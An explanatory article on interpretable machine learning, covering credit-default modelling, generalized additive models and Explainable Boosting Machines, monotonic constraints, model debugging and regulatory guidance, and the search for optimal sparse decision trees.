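# Training Interpretable Machine Learning Models, Explaining Them, and Debugging Them for Accuracy, Discrimination and Security

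## What does it mean to interpret, explain and debug a model?

Interpretable machine learning is the field that deals with models whose predictions people can follow and check. It developed around consequential decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a hospital treats a patient as high-risk, or a card payment looks like fraud. People in the field build models that a person can read, and they explain models that nobody can read directly. They also look for faults in both kinds of model, which they call model debugging, after software debugging.

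### Learning from a table

In supervised learning, a program uses past cases whose outcomes were recorded to derive a rule for predicting the outcome of new cases. In tabular data, each case is a row. One column, the label, holds the outcome, and the other columns are the features, or input variables.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) is a widely used example dataset covering 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien used the records in 2009 to compare six methods of predicting default. Five of the 23 features are the customer's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age. The other eighteen are the repayment status, bill and payment for each month from April to September 2005. The label is 1 if the customer then defaulted and 0 if not. Patrick Hall, a data scientist formerly at the software company H2O.ai, has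 built many of his worked examples on this dataset. His *Residual analysis for model debugging* (2019) gives a default rate of 22.12%, which is 6,636 customers.

PAY_0, the repayment status in September 2005, the last month on record, has a correlation of 0.32 with default, the highest of any feature. (August is PAY_2; there is no PAY_1.) According to the documentation, −1 means that the customer paid duly, 1 means a delay of one month, 2 a delay of two months, and so on up to 9. The values in the data run from −2 to 8, and the documentation doesn't define −2 or 0, although 0 is the median and fills at least a quarter of the rows. Anyone who uses the data has to decide what these two codes mean. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, also interpret the documented value of 1 differently, counting it as on time rather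 than a month late.

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) describes training in compact notation. A training algorithm A takes features X and labels Y and returns a model g, which is meant to approximate f, the unknown process that produced the labels. The algorithm chooses among candidates for g using a loss, which measures how wrong their predictions are. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is log loss. If p is the predicted probability of default, the loss for one customer is −log p if the customer defaulted and −log(1 − p) if not. For a customer who defaulted, the loss is 0.22 if p was 0.8 but 2.30 if p was 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A model that ignored every feature and gave all 30,000 customers the same probability, 22.12%, would have an average log loss of about 0.528, which is the baseline g should improve on.

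A flexible model can keep lowering its loss on the training data by fitting quirks of those rows that will not recur in new data. This is overfitting, and the standard way to detect it is to test the model on data held back from training. Hall trained on 20,946 rows of the Taiwan table and kept 9,054 for testing. His model was a sum of 62 decision trees, added one at a time. Between the 41st tree and the 62nd, the training loss fell from 0.4261 to 0.4230, while the test loss fell only from 0.4266 to 0.4262. Most of what those last trees picked up was therefore peculiar to the training customers. A rising test loss would have been a clear sign of overfitting.

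Such a model outputs a probability, but a lender needs a decision, so someone sets a threshold and the lender treats every customer above it as a likely defaulter. Lowering the threshold catches a larger share of the real defaulters (the recall) but also flags more people who would have paid, which lowers the precision, the share of flagged customers who really do default. Hall chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and remarked that one could probably do better. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a lender that loses far more on one default than it earns on one good customer has no reason to weight them equally, and training the model does not determine what the weights should be.

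### Four kinds of model

A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The version that lenders mostly use is logistic regression, which *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* presents as the workhorse of consumer credit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

The left side is the log-odds of default. Each coefficient β is the change in log-odds when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If the coefficient on months of delay were 0.7, each additional month would roughly double the odds, raising a customer's chance of default from 20% to 33%, or from 50% to 67%.

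A decision tree is a flowchart of questions (is PAY_0 above 1? is the credit limit below 50,000?), with a predicted probability at the end of each branch. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Hall's boosted model has 62 trees, and models with hundreds are common. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. A network may have millions of weights, and a single weight rarely means anything to a reader.

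### Reading a model, or explaining it from outside

An interpretable model's structure shows how it reaches a prediction. With a small decision tree, for example, a loan officer can trace the branch that an applicant followed. A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces, such as a list of the features that raised the applicant's score. The list can be wrong about how the model reached its prediction, whereas the branch is the actual rule that the tree applied.

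Authors do not use the words consistently, and they have been complaining about it for a decade. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term covered several different ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". Hall, Gill and Schmidt likewise found no agreed vocabulary and collected three working definitions from other researchers:

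- Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".
- For Sameer Singh, an explanation is a set of visual or interactive artifacts that describe a model's behaviour well enough for a user to do something with it, such as evaluate the model, predict what it will do or improve it.
- Leilani Gilpin and colleagues hold that an explanation is good when people "can no longer keep asking why".

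Singh's definition is the easiest to test, because one can give people the artifacts and see whether they perform the task. Gilpin's is harder to apply, because people also stop asking why when an answer merely soothes them. The first definition makes interpretability an ability to explain, which blurs the distinction between interpretability and explanation. Hall and colleagues define the terms separately. They use "explainable machine learning" mostly for post-hoc analysis, and "interpretable models" for linear models, trees, rule-based models and more complex models under constraints. Arrieta and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field's terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. As *NEWRON* (2021) summarizes their usage, interpretability is a passive feature of a model, while explainability is an active one that covers whatever somebody does to reveal the model's inner workings.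 *Inherently interpretable machine learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2025) presents the two approaches as contrasting paradigms.

Lipton's more lasting contribution was to distinguish three kinds of understanding. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in the model in reasonable time. Decomposability means that a person can understand each input and each weight separately, without holding the whole model in mind. Algorithmic transparency means that a person understands only the training algorithm, for example through a proof that it will always settle on one solution. Other writers use different names for the same ideas. For example, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates simulatability with what Christoph Molnar and colleagues call global holistic interpretability.

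Once these levels are distinguished, some common claims about which models are interpretable look weaker. No one can simulate a linear model with thousands of features, and Lipton argued that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, so a person can follow one applicant through it in ten steps but can't take in the whole tree. Individual weights are also easy to misread, because each depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may show a positive or a negative association with flu risk depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or weak immunity, so anyone who reads the weight as a fact about vaccines will be misled.

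Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has parts that make sense. This does not seem to follow, because anyone can work out a three-term sum over anonymised columns by hand without knowing what it represents.

Hall broadens the term in a different way. He calls his 62-tree model interpretable because he imposed monotonic constraints on it, so the predicted risk can only rise, or only fall, as a given feature rises. Nobody could simulate 62 trees, each up to fifteen questions deep, but a reader can rely on knowing the direction in which each feature can move the predicted risk. This is useful, though much less than Lipton's first level requires, and it fits the view of Hall and colleagues that interpretability comes in degrees.

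### What an average score hides

Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on held-out data does not reflect the real consequences of using it. He took his example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The prediction was correct on the data, where asthmatics died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true, and testing the model on the old records would not have revealed the problem.

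Overall accuracy can hide other faults. On the Taiwan data, a model that predicts "no default" for everybody is right 77.9% of the time but is useless. In an invented example, a model is right about 82% of the 9,054 test customers but only about half of a particular 200, say young customers with one recent late payment. Bringing those 200 up to the level of the rest would raise overall accuracy by less than one point, which a modeller who looks only at the average could easily mistake for noise.

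Debugging means finding and fixing such faults. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) lists wrong predictions, discrimination, security vulnerabilities, leaks of private data, and decay as the incoming data change. It also counts opacity as a fault, because a model is hard to fix when people can't see how it works. Hall, Gill and Schmidt distinguish understanding a model from trusting it. They judge that a boosted model of the Taiwan data, which relied too heavily on PAY_0, was explainable but probably not trustworthy. Their opposite example is the neural networks that financial firms trusted for years to detect fraud because they performed well, though by today's standards nobody could explain them.

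### From bank examiners to notebooks

Much of this work is older than the terms now used for it. American bank supervisors had guidance for examining credit scoring models by 1997. In *Model Validation* (2000), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked them to compare their models with other models, check predictions against what later happened, and have independent reviewers examine the logic. The OCC also praised reports that showed "what if" scenarios.

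The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) extended this into a programme covering a model's whole life. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with the independence and standing to get a model changed. The supervisors warned that a large jump in output after a small change in input can indicate instability. They also warned against reading too much into a disagreement with a benchmark, since the benchmark is only another prediction. They did not consider good results on held-out data a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes from a later period.

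Model debugging also draws on software engineering. O'Reilly's *Engineering Machine Learning for Human Trust and Understanding* starts from the observation that a machine learning system is software, so its builders should first test the data-processing code, the connections between components and the user interface as they would in any other program, and then turn to problems specific to models.

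Hall and his co-workers combined these traditions with the new explanation methods. In *Practical Techniques for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Hall, Gill and Chan (2018) published a set of notebooks on constrained boosting, several explanation methods and sensitivity analysis. The notebooks mix runnable code with commentary. The three came from financial services and insurance, where regulators expect explanations. Hall opened a larger collection a few weeks later, and its description, in Ecosyste.ms' *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, already covers training interpretable models, explaining models, and debugging them "for accuracy, discrimination, and security".

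By the end of 2019, Hall and Burt had sorted debugging into four methods. Sensitivity analysis means changing or inventing inputs to see what the model predicts, either by searching for rows that produce strange answers or by feeding it large amounts of random data. Residual analysis means studying the model's errors, case by case and group by group. It requires the true outcomes, so it is always possible during training but often awkward in live monitoring. A benchmark model is a simpler, trusted model that runs alongside the complex one, and the useful cases to examine are those the simple model got right and the complex one got wrong. In a security audit, the organisation tries known attacks on its own model. A bank examiner in 2011 would have been familiar with the first three methods. The fourth comes from computer security, where firms have long hired people to break into their systems.

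Gill, Hall and others published a study of mortgage lending in 2020, and Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) brought the programme together in a book, *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*. On April 17, 2026, the American banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew the 1997 credit scoring guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies accept that for some models, reviewing the underlying theory is less practical than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI.

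## How do additive models and monotonic constraints make a model readable?

Logistic regression is easy to read because it is a sum in which each feature adds or subtracts some amount. But each amount has to change in a straight line with the feature's value. If the risk of default falls steeply between the ages of 20 and 30, stays level until 60 and then rises, a single coefficient can't describe the pattern. Generalized additive models (GAMs), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, keep the sum but replace the straight lines with curves.

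### One curve per feature

The formula for a GAM is:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts E[y] to the scale on which the terms add up, usually log-odds, as in logistic regression. The number b is a base score. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of one feature into points.

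Suppose a lender's model has a base score of −1.5. An applicant's late payments add 1.2, heavy use of credit cards adds 0.6, and age subtracts 0.3. The score is −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0, and the chance of default is 1/(1 + e⁰), or 50%. Without the late-payment term, the score would be −1.2 and the chance 23%. The lender needs no separate method to measure the effect of late payments, because the model used the 1.2 to compute its prediction. Sorting the terms by size also gives a first draft of the reason codes, the short statements of main factors that lenders give to rejected applicants.

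A term of 1.2 always multiplies the odds by 3.3, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score. For an applicant whose score is otherwise −4, it raises the chance of default only from 1.8% to 5.7%. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training cases, which lets them delete a curve without changing the average score. With curves centred this way, the 23% describes a similar applicant whose late payments contribute the average amount, which is zero. An applicant with no late payments would probably have a negative term and an even lower risk.

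A plain sum cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In Caruana and colleagues' data on pneumonia deaths, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A GA2M, short for a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, adds terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

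A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour for the points.

### Training an Explainable Boosting Machine

Early GAMs mostly used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) instead builds its curves from very small decision trees. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) published it as part of Microsoft's open-source package of the same name. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists the current defaults for yes-or-no outcomes. With these defaults, training goes roughly as follows.

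1. The program divides each numeric feature into at most 1,024 bins. A curve is then a list of numbers, one per bin, and all of them start at zero.
2. It takes one feature and fits a tree with two leaves, which is a single yes-or-no question, to the model's current errors. It multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate of 0.015 and adds the result to that feature's curve. If the tree suggests raising the score of everyone at least two months late by 0.8, the program raises it by 0.012. It then updates the errors and moves on to another feature, for thousands of rounds.
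3. It holds back 15% of the training rows and stops once the predictions for those rows have gone 100 rounds without improving.
4. It repeats the process on 14 random resamples of the training rows and averages the 14 versions of each curve. The spread among the versions gives the curve its error bars.
5. It ranks pairs of features by how far each would reduce the errors that the single curves leave behind. It then trains terms for the best pairs in the same way, on a coarser grid of 64 bins per feature.

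An EBM may contain many thousands of trees, far more than the 62 in Hall's boosted model of the Taiwan credit card data, yet it is much easier to read. Each of its trees uses only one feature or one pair, so the program can add all the trees for a feature into a single lookup table. Hall's trees mix many features along each branch, so they can't be combined this way.

The original version of the program updated the features strictly in turn. Because the steps are so small, two features that carry the same information share the credit, rather than all of it going to the first. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, the default since February 2024 has also included greedy steps, which update whichever feature reduces the error most, and this may change the curves.

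A person needs to choose the number of pairs. The default for yes-or-no outcomes is three times the number of features, so the Taiwan table's 23 features would produce 69 heat maps on top of 23 curves. InterpretML advises choosing the number with readability in mind, for example by starting with too many pairs and dropping the least important.

Neural additive models have the same formula but use a small neural network for each feature. The networks train together, and a person reads each one by plotting its output against its feature. A related design, NODE-GAM, uses trees in a form that neural network software can train. Neither design changes what the reader sees, and they may not improve accuracy. In a 2026 comparison on hourly bike rentals, the additive version of NODE-GAM had an average error of 100.2, compared with 99.8 for the additive EBM.

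### The pneumonia model and its repair

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a less accurate rule-learning program exposed the pattern Lipton later used as an example, in which asthma seems to lower the risk of death.

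The researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because most such patients would have gone straight into hospital, often into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The team knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the network anyway because they could not tell what similar errors it had learned. It might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the asthma error by changing one weight.

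Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many trees. The asthma term was again negative, as were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause for all three, although the original study had noticed only asthma. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because no patients had values in that range. Apparently the hospitals had entered any normal heart rate as 0, which was the value recorded for 91% of patients.

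A person can edit such a model by setting the asthma curve to zero or by redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. InterpretML now includes functions for removing or rescaling a term. Neither edit recovers the true risk, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without aggressive care. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, which is still too optimistic if asthma is dangerous, and redrawing it replaces the data with a doctor's estimate. Any pairwise term that includes asthma needs review too. Deleting the term also differs from retraining without the feature, because the retrained curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb much of the same pattern.

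The edited model may well score worse on the old records, because the pattern that the edit removes helps predict outcomes in them. Whether the pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what happens under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

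### Constraining the direction of an effect

Hall imposed monotonic constraints on his boosted model. These are rules, based on human knowledge and set before training, about whether the predicted risk may rise or fall as a feature increases.

In gradient boosting, the program enforces such a rule inside every tree. If the rule is that risk may only rise with months of delay, the program rejects any split on delay that would give the group with longer delays the lower risk. Later splits on other features could still give a leaf on the short-delay side a higher value than a leaf on the long-delay side, so the program also limits the values of all leaves below the split.

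*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how the LightGBM library set these limits at the time. If the first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, no later value on the left can exceed the midpoint, 0.45, and none on the right can fall below it. As the feature increases, each tree's prediction then rises or stays the same, and so does the sum of the predictions.

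The midpoint is stricter than necessary. In the paper's example, the right side later splits on a second feature into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8, and some cases on the left, in the same range of that feature as the 0.8 leaf, have a true value of 0.7. The old method caps them at 0.45. A looser method that keeps one ceiling for the whole left side allows 0.5, and a slower one that tracks which leaves border each other allows the correct 0.7. The improvements on census income data were small. The best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point.

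The constraints also seem to reduce performance very little when there is plenty of data. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosting on five public credit datasets, including the Taiwan one. The constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2% on the large datasets, and by 2 to 3% on smaller ones where they covered many features.

Koklev also recommends checking that the numeric order of a feature's codes matches their economic meaning. This matters for PAY_0 in the Taiwan data because its codes −2 and 0 are undefined. An increasing constraint forces the model to treat −2 as no riskier than −1, and −1 as no riskier than 0, so a modeller who adds it is making an assumption about what the undefined codes mean, perhaps without noticing.

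A monotonic ensemble is still not fully readable. The constraints guarantee the direction of an effect, but a lender can't say how much an extra month of delay will add to the prediction without running the model, because the amount depends on the other features in each tree's branches. In an additive model without pairwise interactions, one curve shows both the direction and the size of a feature's effect.

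InterpretML's documentation recommends against imposing monotonic constraints on an EBM during training, because boosting may compensate through a correlated feature and hide the violation. For example, a constraint could keep the asthma term at zero or above while the wheezing term lowers the predicted risk instead. The documentation suggests training without the constraint, inspecting the feature's curve, and then replacing it with a close-fitting monotonic one. This replacement does not change the pairwise terms, so a feature that must be monotonic overall has to be left out of them. The reasoning seems to apply to constrained boosting in general, where the compensation would be harder to spot because there is no curve to inspect.

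### Correlated features

A more basic objection is that correlation may also make the curves arbitrary. If two features were exact copies, a model could assign the whole effect to either one or split it between them without changing any prediction. Real features are rarely copies, but the repayment statuses for August and September in the Taiwan data plausibly overlap a good deal, so two equally good models could produce different main reasons for the same applicant. Caruana and colleagues concede that their curves, like the weights in Lipton's flu example, depend on which other features are in the model, and they warn against reading any curve causally.

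The objection is valid but limited, because the score for a single prediction is still the sum of those terms.

Pairwise terms are less reliable. Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, report that EBMs can pick spurious interactions with redundant features, and that one feature can dominate the selected pairs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, tested FAST, the standard procedure for choosing an EBM's pairs. When they gave it 400 rows instead of 500, only about 60% of its eight chosen pairs stayed the same. They also took interactions from a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on many artificial tables. Its choices overlapped by 75% in the same test, and EBMs that used them generally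 predicted better across 79 small datasets. Readers should probably not attach much meaning to which pairs a default EBM shows as heat maps.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

The training algorithm affects a GAM's curves even when the features and data are the same. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four leading kinds differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, however, a greedy variant of the EBM showed no effect of race on reoffending, while a spline model of similar accuracy showed a strong one. The curve for length of stay rose steeply in the spline model but was flat under a third algorithm, which penalizes changes in the curve. Auditors who each saw only one of these models could therefore reach opposite conclusions.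 Models that concentrate on few features can also serve rare groups worse.

In some of the disagreements, one model is right. In a set of intensive-care records, someone had replaced missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. The patients with missing values were mostly healthier ones, so the risk of death in those records drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM showed the drop, while the spline model smoothed it away and distorted the curve for nearby patients. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

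Tree-based models can also show jumps that aren't in the true curve. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from known curves to compare each model with the truth. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225. The researchers nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs and rank the EBM first overall. Their ranking adds up each model's places on six properties, and the EBM leads a GAM made with the boosting library XGBoost by only half a point. The EBM scored 38 out of 100 for how well it recovered the known curves in its worst case, which is the test closest to measuring whether the curves are right. Two other algorithms scored 54 and 52, and splines scored 35. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is an author of the comparison, and the study predates the greedy steps in today's default EBM. It is safer to train more than one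 kind of GAM and check the data behind any jump that only one of them shows.

### Curves too complicated to check

Although the terms of EBMs and NODE-GAMs can be plotted, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that they have so many local bumps that an expert cannot compare them with existing knowledge. The Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) instead restricts every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Eight numbers describe each term: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. The model also learns which two features each term should use, starting with a weighted mix of all the features and gradually concentrating the weight on one feature per axis. In a three-term model of survival on the Titanic, one term is a hill centred on women in first class, which a historian could check at a glance.

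On the bike-sharing data, a table of 17,379 hours with 13 features, Koike measured the root mean squared error of each model, a kind of average error that gives large misses extra weight:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| EBM, single curves only | 99.8 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 |

BAM can use pairs of features and the additive EBM can't. Bike rentals depend heavily on interactions, such as the one between the hour and whether it is a working day, so the fall in error from 100 to 66 does not show that simple shapes predict better. The fairer comparison is with the EBM that has pairs. BAM's error is a third higher than that model's, but a reader has only 15 plots to check, while the EBM's default settings allow up to 65 heat maps as well as the 13 curves. On the census income data, where interactions seem to matter less, BAM's AUC was 0.912,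 below the additive EBM's 0.928.

Zhao and Welsch (2026) similarly object in *FlagGAM* that a flexible curve does not give a doctor a short rule to pass on. They replace each curve with thresholds, such as a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 as a sign of advanced liver disease. On a German credit dataset, their model had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.792 for the EBM.

Koike did not test whether people understand BAM's plots better. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests this for another simplification, which replaces heat maps with a few curves per feature, such as one curve of the hour for working days and another for days off. In the test, 25 people answered questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. They got 34% right using a GA2M's curve and heat maps, and 54% right using the simpler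 curves. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better with the GA2M, getting 31% right.

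## How are small decision trees, rule lists and scorecards found?

An additive model with dozens of plots still takes a long time to check. A decision tree with a handful of leaves (its endpoints), a short list of if-then rules, or a scorecard of whole-number points can fit on an index card. Such a model uses only a few conditions, so its accuracy depends heavily on which ones the training program picks.

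### How greedy trees go wrong

The standard program for growing trees is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the training rows, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups purest. The usual measure is Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of defaulters in a group. It ranges from 0 for a group with only one outcome to 0.5 for an evenly mixed group. CART then repeats the process inside each group until it reaches a size limit or the outcomes are all the same. It may prune branches afterwards, but it never replaces an early split with a better one, which is why people call it greedy.

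Suppose a lender has 400 borrowers. Half have a seasonal income, and half of each income group have a seasonal repayment schedule. Borrowers default exactly when the schedule doesn't match the income. A tree with two levels and four leaves can predict every outcome, but a first split on income or schedule alone doesn't reduce impurity, because half the borrowers in each resulting group still default. If store cards are slightly more common among defaulters (55%) than among the others (45%), and otherwise unrelated to income or schedule, CART splits on store cards first. With two levels it then gets 45% of the borrowers wrong. A third level could fix this, but the tree would need eight leaves instead of four.

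Milder versions of the problem are common. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues generated artificial data from random trees three levels deep. When CART was limited to three levels, its accuracy stopped improving at 98% after about 1,000 rows, because it kept choosing the same early splits however many rows were added. Without the limit, it reached 100% but used 11 leaves when eight were enough.

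Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) objects that the B applies to CART, which does not optimise any overall objective, and not to decision trees in general.

### A price for each leaf

Optimal methods start by defining the best tree. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

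R = error + λ × number of leaves

The error is the share of training rows that the tree gets wrong, and λ is a penalty per leaf that a person sets. At λ = 0.01, a three-leaf tree with 20% error scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23, which is better than the 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25 of an eight-leaf tree with 17% error. The larger tree has five more leaves and three percentage points less error, so its score is lower only if λ is below 0.006.

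The choice of error measure matters as much as the penalty per leaf. On the Taiwan credit card data, a single leaf that predicts "no default" for everybody has an error of 22.12% and scores 0.2312, so a three-leaf tree with 20% error would score only slightly better. Lin and colleagues' program, GOSDT, can therefore minimise other losses, including one that counts a missed defaulter as several false alarms.

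### Ruling out trees without building them

Finding the tree with the lowest R is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but it is often feasible in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that general-purpose solvers for such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

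GOSDT combines two techniques. One is dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. A split divides the rows into two groups, and the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other group or on which earlier splits produced it. For example, customers under 25 with a late payment form the same group whether the tree splits first on age or on late payments. GOSDT therefore identifies a subproblem by the rows it contains.

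Branch and bound keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best score each group could achieve. Errors count as a share of the whole table, so the scores of two groups add up. The upper bound starts at the score of a single leaf. The lower bound starts at λ plus the errors that no tree could avoid, which come from rows with identical features but different outcomes. Both bounds tighten as the search proceeds.

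If 300 of 1,000 customers defaulted and λ = 0.01, a single leaf scores 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. Splitting on a recent late payment gives one group of 250, of whom 180 defaulted, and another of 750, of whom 120 defaulted. Two leaves would make 70 + 120 = 190 errors, so the upper bound falls to 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.21. If the program has also found that the two groups produced by a split on credit limit cannot score below 0.09 and 0.13, any tree that starts with that split scores at least 0.22, and the program discards all such trees without building them. It can also stop splitting any group in which a single leaf makes ten errors or fewer, because one more leaf adds as much to the score as ten errors.

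When the two bounds for the whole table meet, the program has proved that no permitted tree scores lower than the one it found. If someone stops it early with bounds of 0.18 and 0.20, they know that their tree's score is within 0.02 of the best possible. CART doesn't show how far its tree's score is from the best.

### Searching fully near the root only

In the worst case, k yes-or-no features and d levels produce about (2k)^d subproblems. With 50 features, that is a million at three levels and ten billion at five. The bounds remove many of these, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. Van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD, a fast optimal method, on artificial data with 100,000 rows. A four-level tree took seconds with 100 features and more than two hours with 300. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, made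 STreeD up to 121 times faster by restricting it to some of the features and merging the rows that became identical as a result. Merging does not change the answer for a fixed set of features. Even with both changes, the growth with depth is still exponential.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, a program that reserves thorough search for the splits where it matters most. For a five-level tree, it works roughly as follows.

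1. It searches over the splits in the first two levels, using GOSDT's bounds. It scores each candidate by letting a greedy method complete the tree.
2. It keeps the best top part and throws away the greedy branches.
3. It runs a full search for the best subtree in each remaining group, which is now a much smaller problem.

Babbar and colleagues justified this empirically by listing the near-optimal trees (the Rashomon set) for six datasets. They found that splits lower in the tree were generally more likely to be the ones a greedy method would choose. A little lookahead can therefore be enough, as in the example of borrowers with seasonal incomes. Once the first split is on income, a greedy method immediately splits on the repayment schedule.

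SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than other methods that produce comparable trees, with almost no loss of accuracy on test data. On the bike rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000, close to the researchers' 1,200-second limit. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead one level at a time and usually took about a second. Its training score R could be as close as 0.001 to the optimum. However, neither SPLIT nor LicketySPLIT can prove that its tree is the best. For very small trees, SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT, but both then finish in about a second.

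### How much accuracy is at stake

Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. Other researchers had found CART more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement to whether CART was given the same depth limit. Under the same limit, optimal trees were more accurate on 109 real datasets by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 points at three, four and five levels. CART without a limit was marginally more accurate than the five-level optimal trees, but its trees were five times larger. A modeller who doesn't mind a large tree therefore gains little from optimal search. Van der Linden also led the development of STreeD, the optimal method in this comparison, though the result for unlimited CART does not favour STreeD.

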